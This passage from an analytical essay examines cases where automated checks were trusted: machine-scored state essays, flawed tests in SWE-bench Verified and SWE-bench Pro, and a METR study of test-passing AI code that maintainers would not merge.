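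The state already had people check about 10% of the machine-scored essays. If that sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores, but the fault was discovered only after a teacher complained. A check like this can miss a fault if the results are combined into one statewide average, because 1,400 errors are only 0.2% of the total. The errors would be easier to see in averages for each question and each day.

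This was a failure of monitoring, but it doesn't show that the state trusted the grader too early, because a temporary fault can affect a grader that did well in every earlier test. To call the decision premature, we would need evidence that the state had tested the grader too little before using it.

### Coding benchmarks that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model writes a code change for each problem, and automated tests pass or fail it. AI companies used pass rates as evidence of how well their models could program, so faulty tests could mislead anyone who chose a model by its score.

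OpenAI had reason to trust these tests, because it created the benchmark in 2024 by having software developers remove problems with unfair tests or unclear instructions from an earlier collection. But in February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that could reject correct solutions. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

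The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. We can't apply the 59.4% to all 500, because OpenAI audited the problems on which faulty tests were most likely. Like the Texas rescores, the audit started from fails, so it was suited to finding false fails but couldn't measure how often the tests passed bad code on the other 362 problems. When a model had seen a problem in training, the tests may correctly pass its code, but the pass is weaker evidence that the model could solve a new problem.

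OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after judging about 30% of its 731 tasks (roughly 220) to be broken. A task can be broken because its tests reject good code, its tests accept bad code, or its instructions leave out something the tests require, so the 30% is neither a false-fail rate nor a false-pass rate.

This is the clearest of the four cases of premature trust. OpenAI had just learned from SWE-bench Verified that an initial screening can leave many faulty tests in place, yet it endorsed SWE-bench Pro without evidence that its tasks were sound enough. Five months later, it found that many weren't. A similar audit before the endorsement would probably have exposed the problem.

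### Code that passed but wasn't ready

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

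That estimate already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so it would report a 34% approval rate as 50%. Without this adjustment, rejections that human code also gets would have counted against the models.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were badly written, a fault the tests were never designed to detect. Only the first group are false passes if the reference label is "solves the problem", but both groups are if the label is "ready to accept". The AI models also had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't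 have produced acceptable code.

Whether anyone trusted the tests too early depends on how they used a passing result. A researcher comparing two models on the same problems needed to trust the tests much less than a company letting code into its product without review. METR's study gives no example of a company skipping review because code passed, but it shows that these tests alone wouldn't justify doing so.
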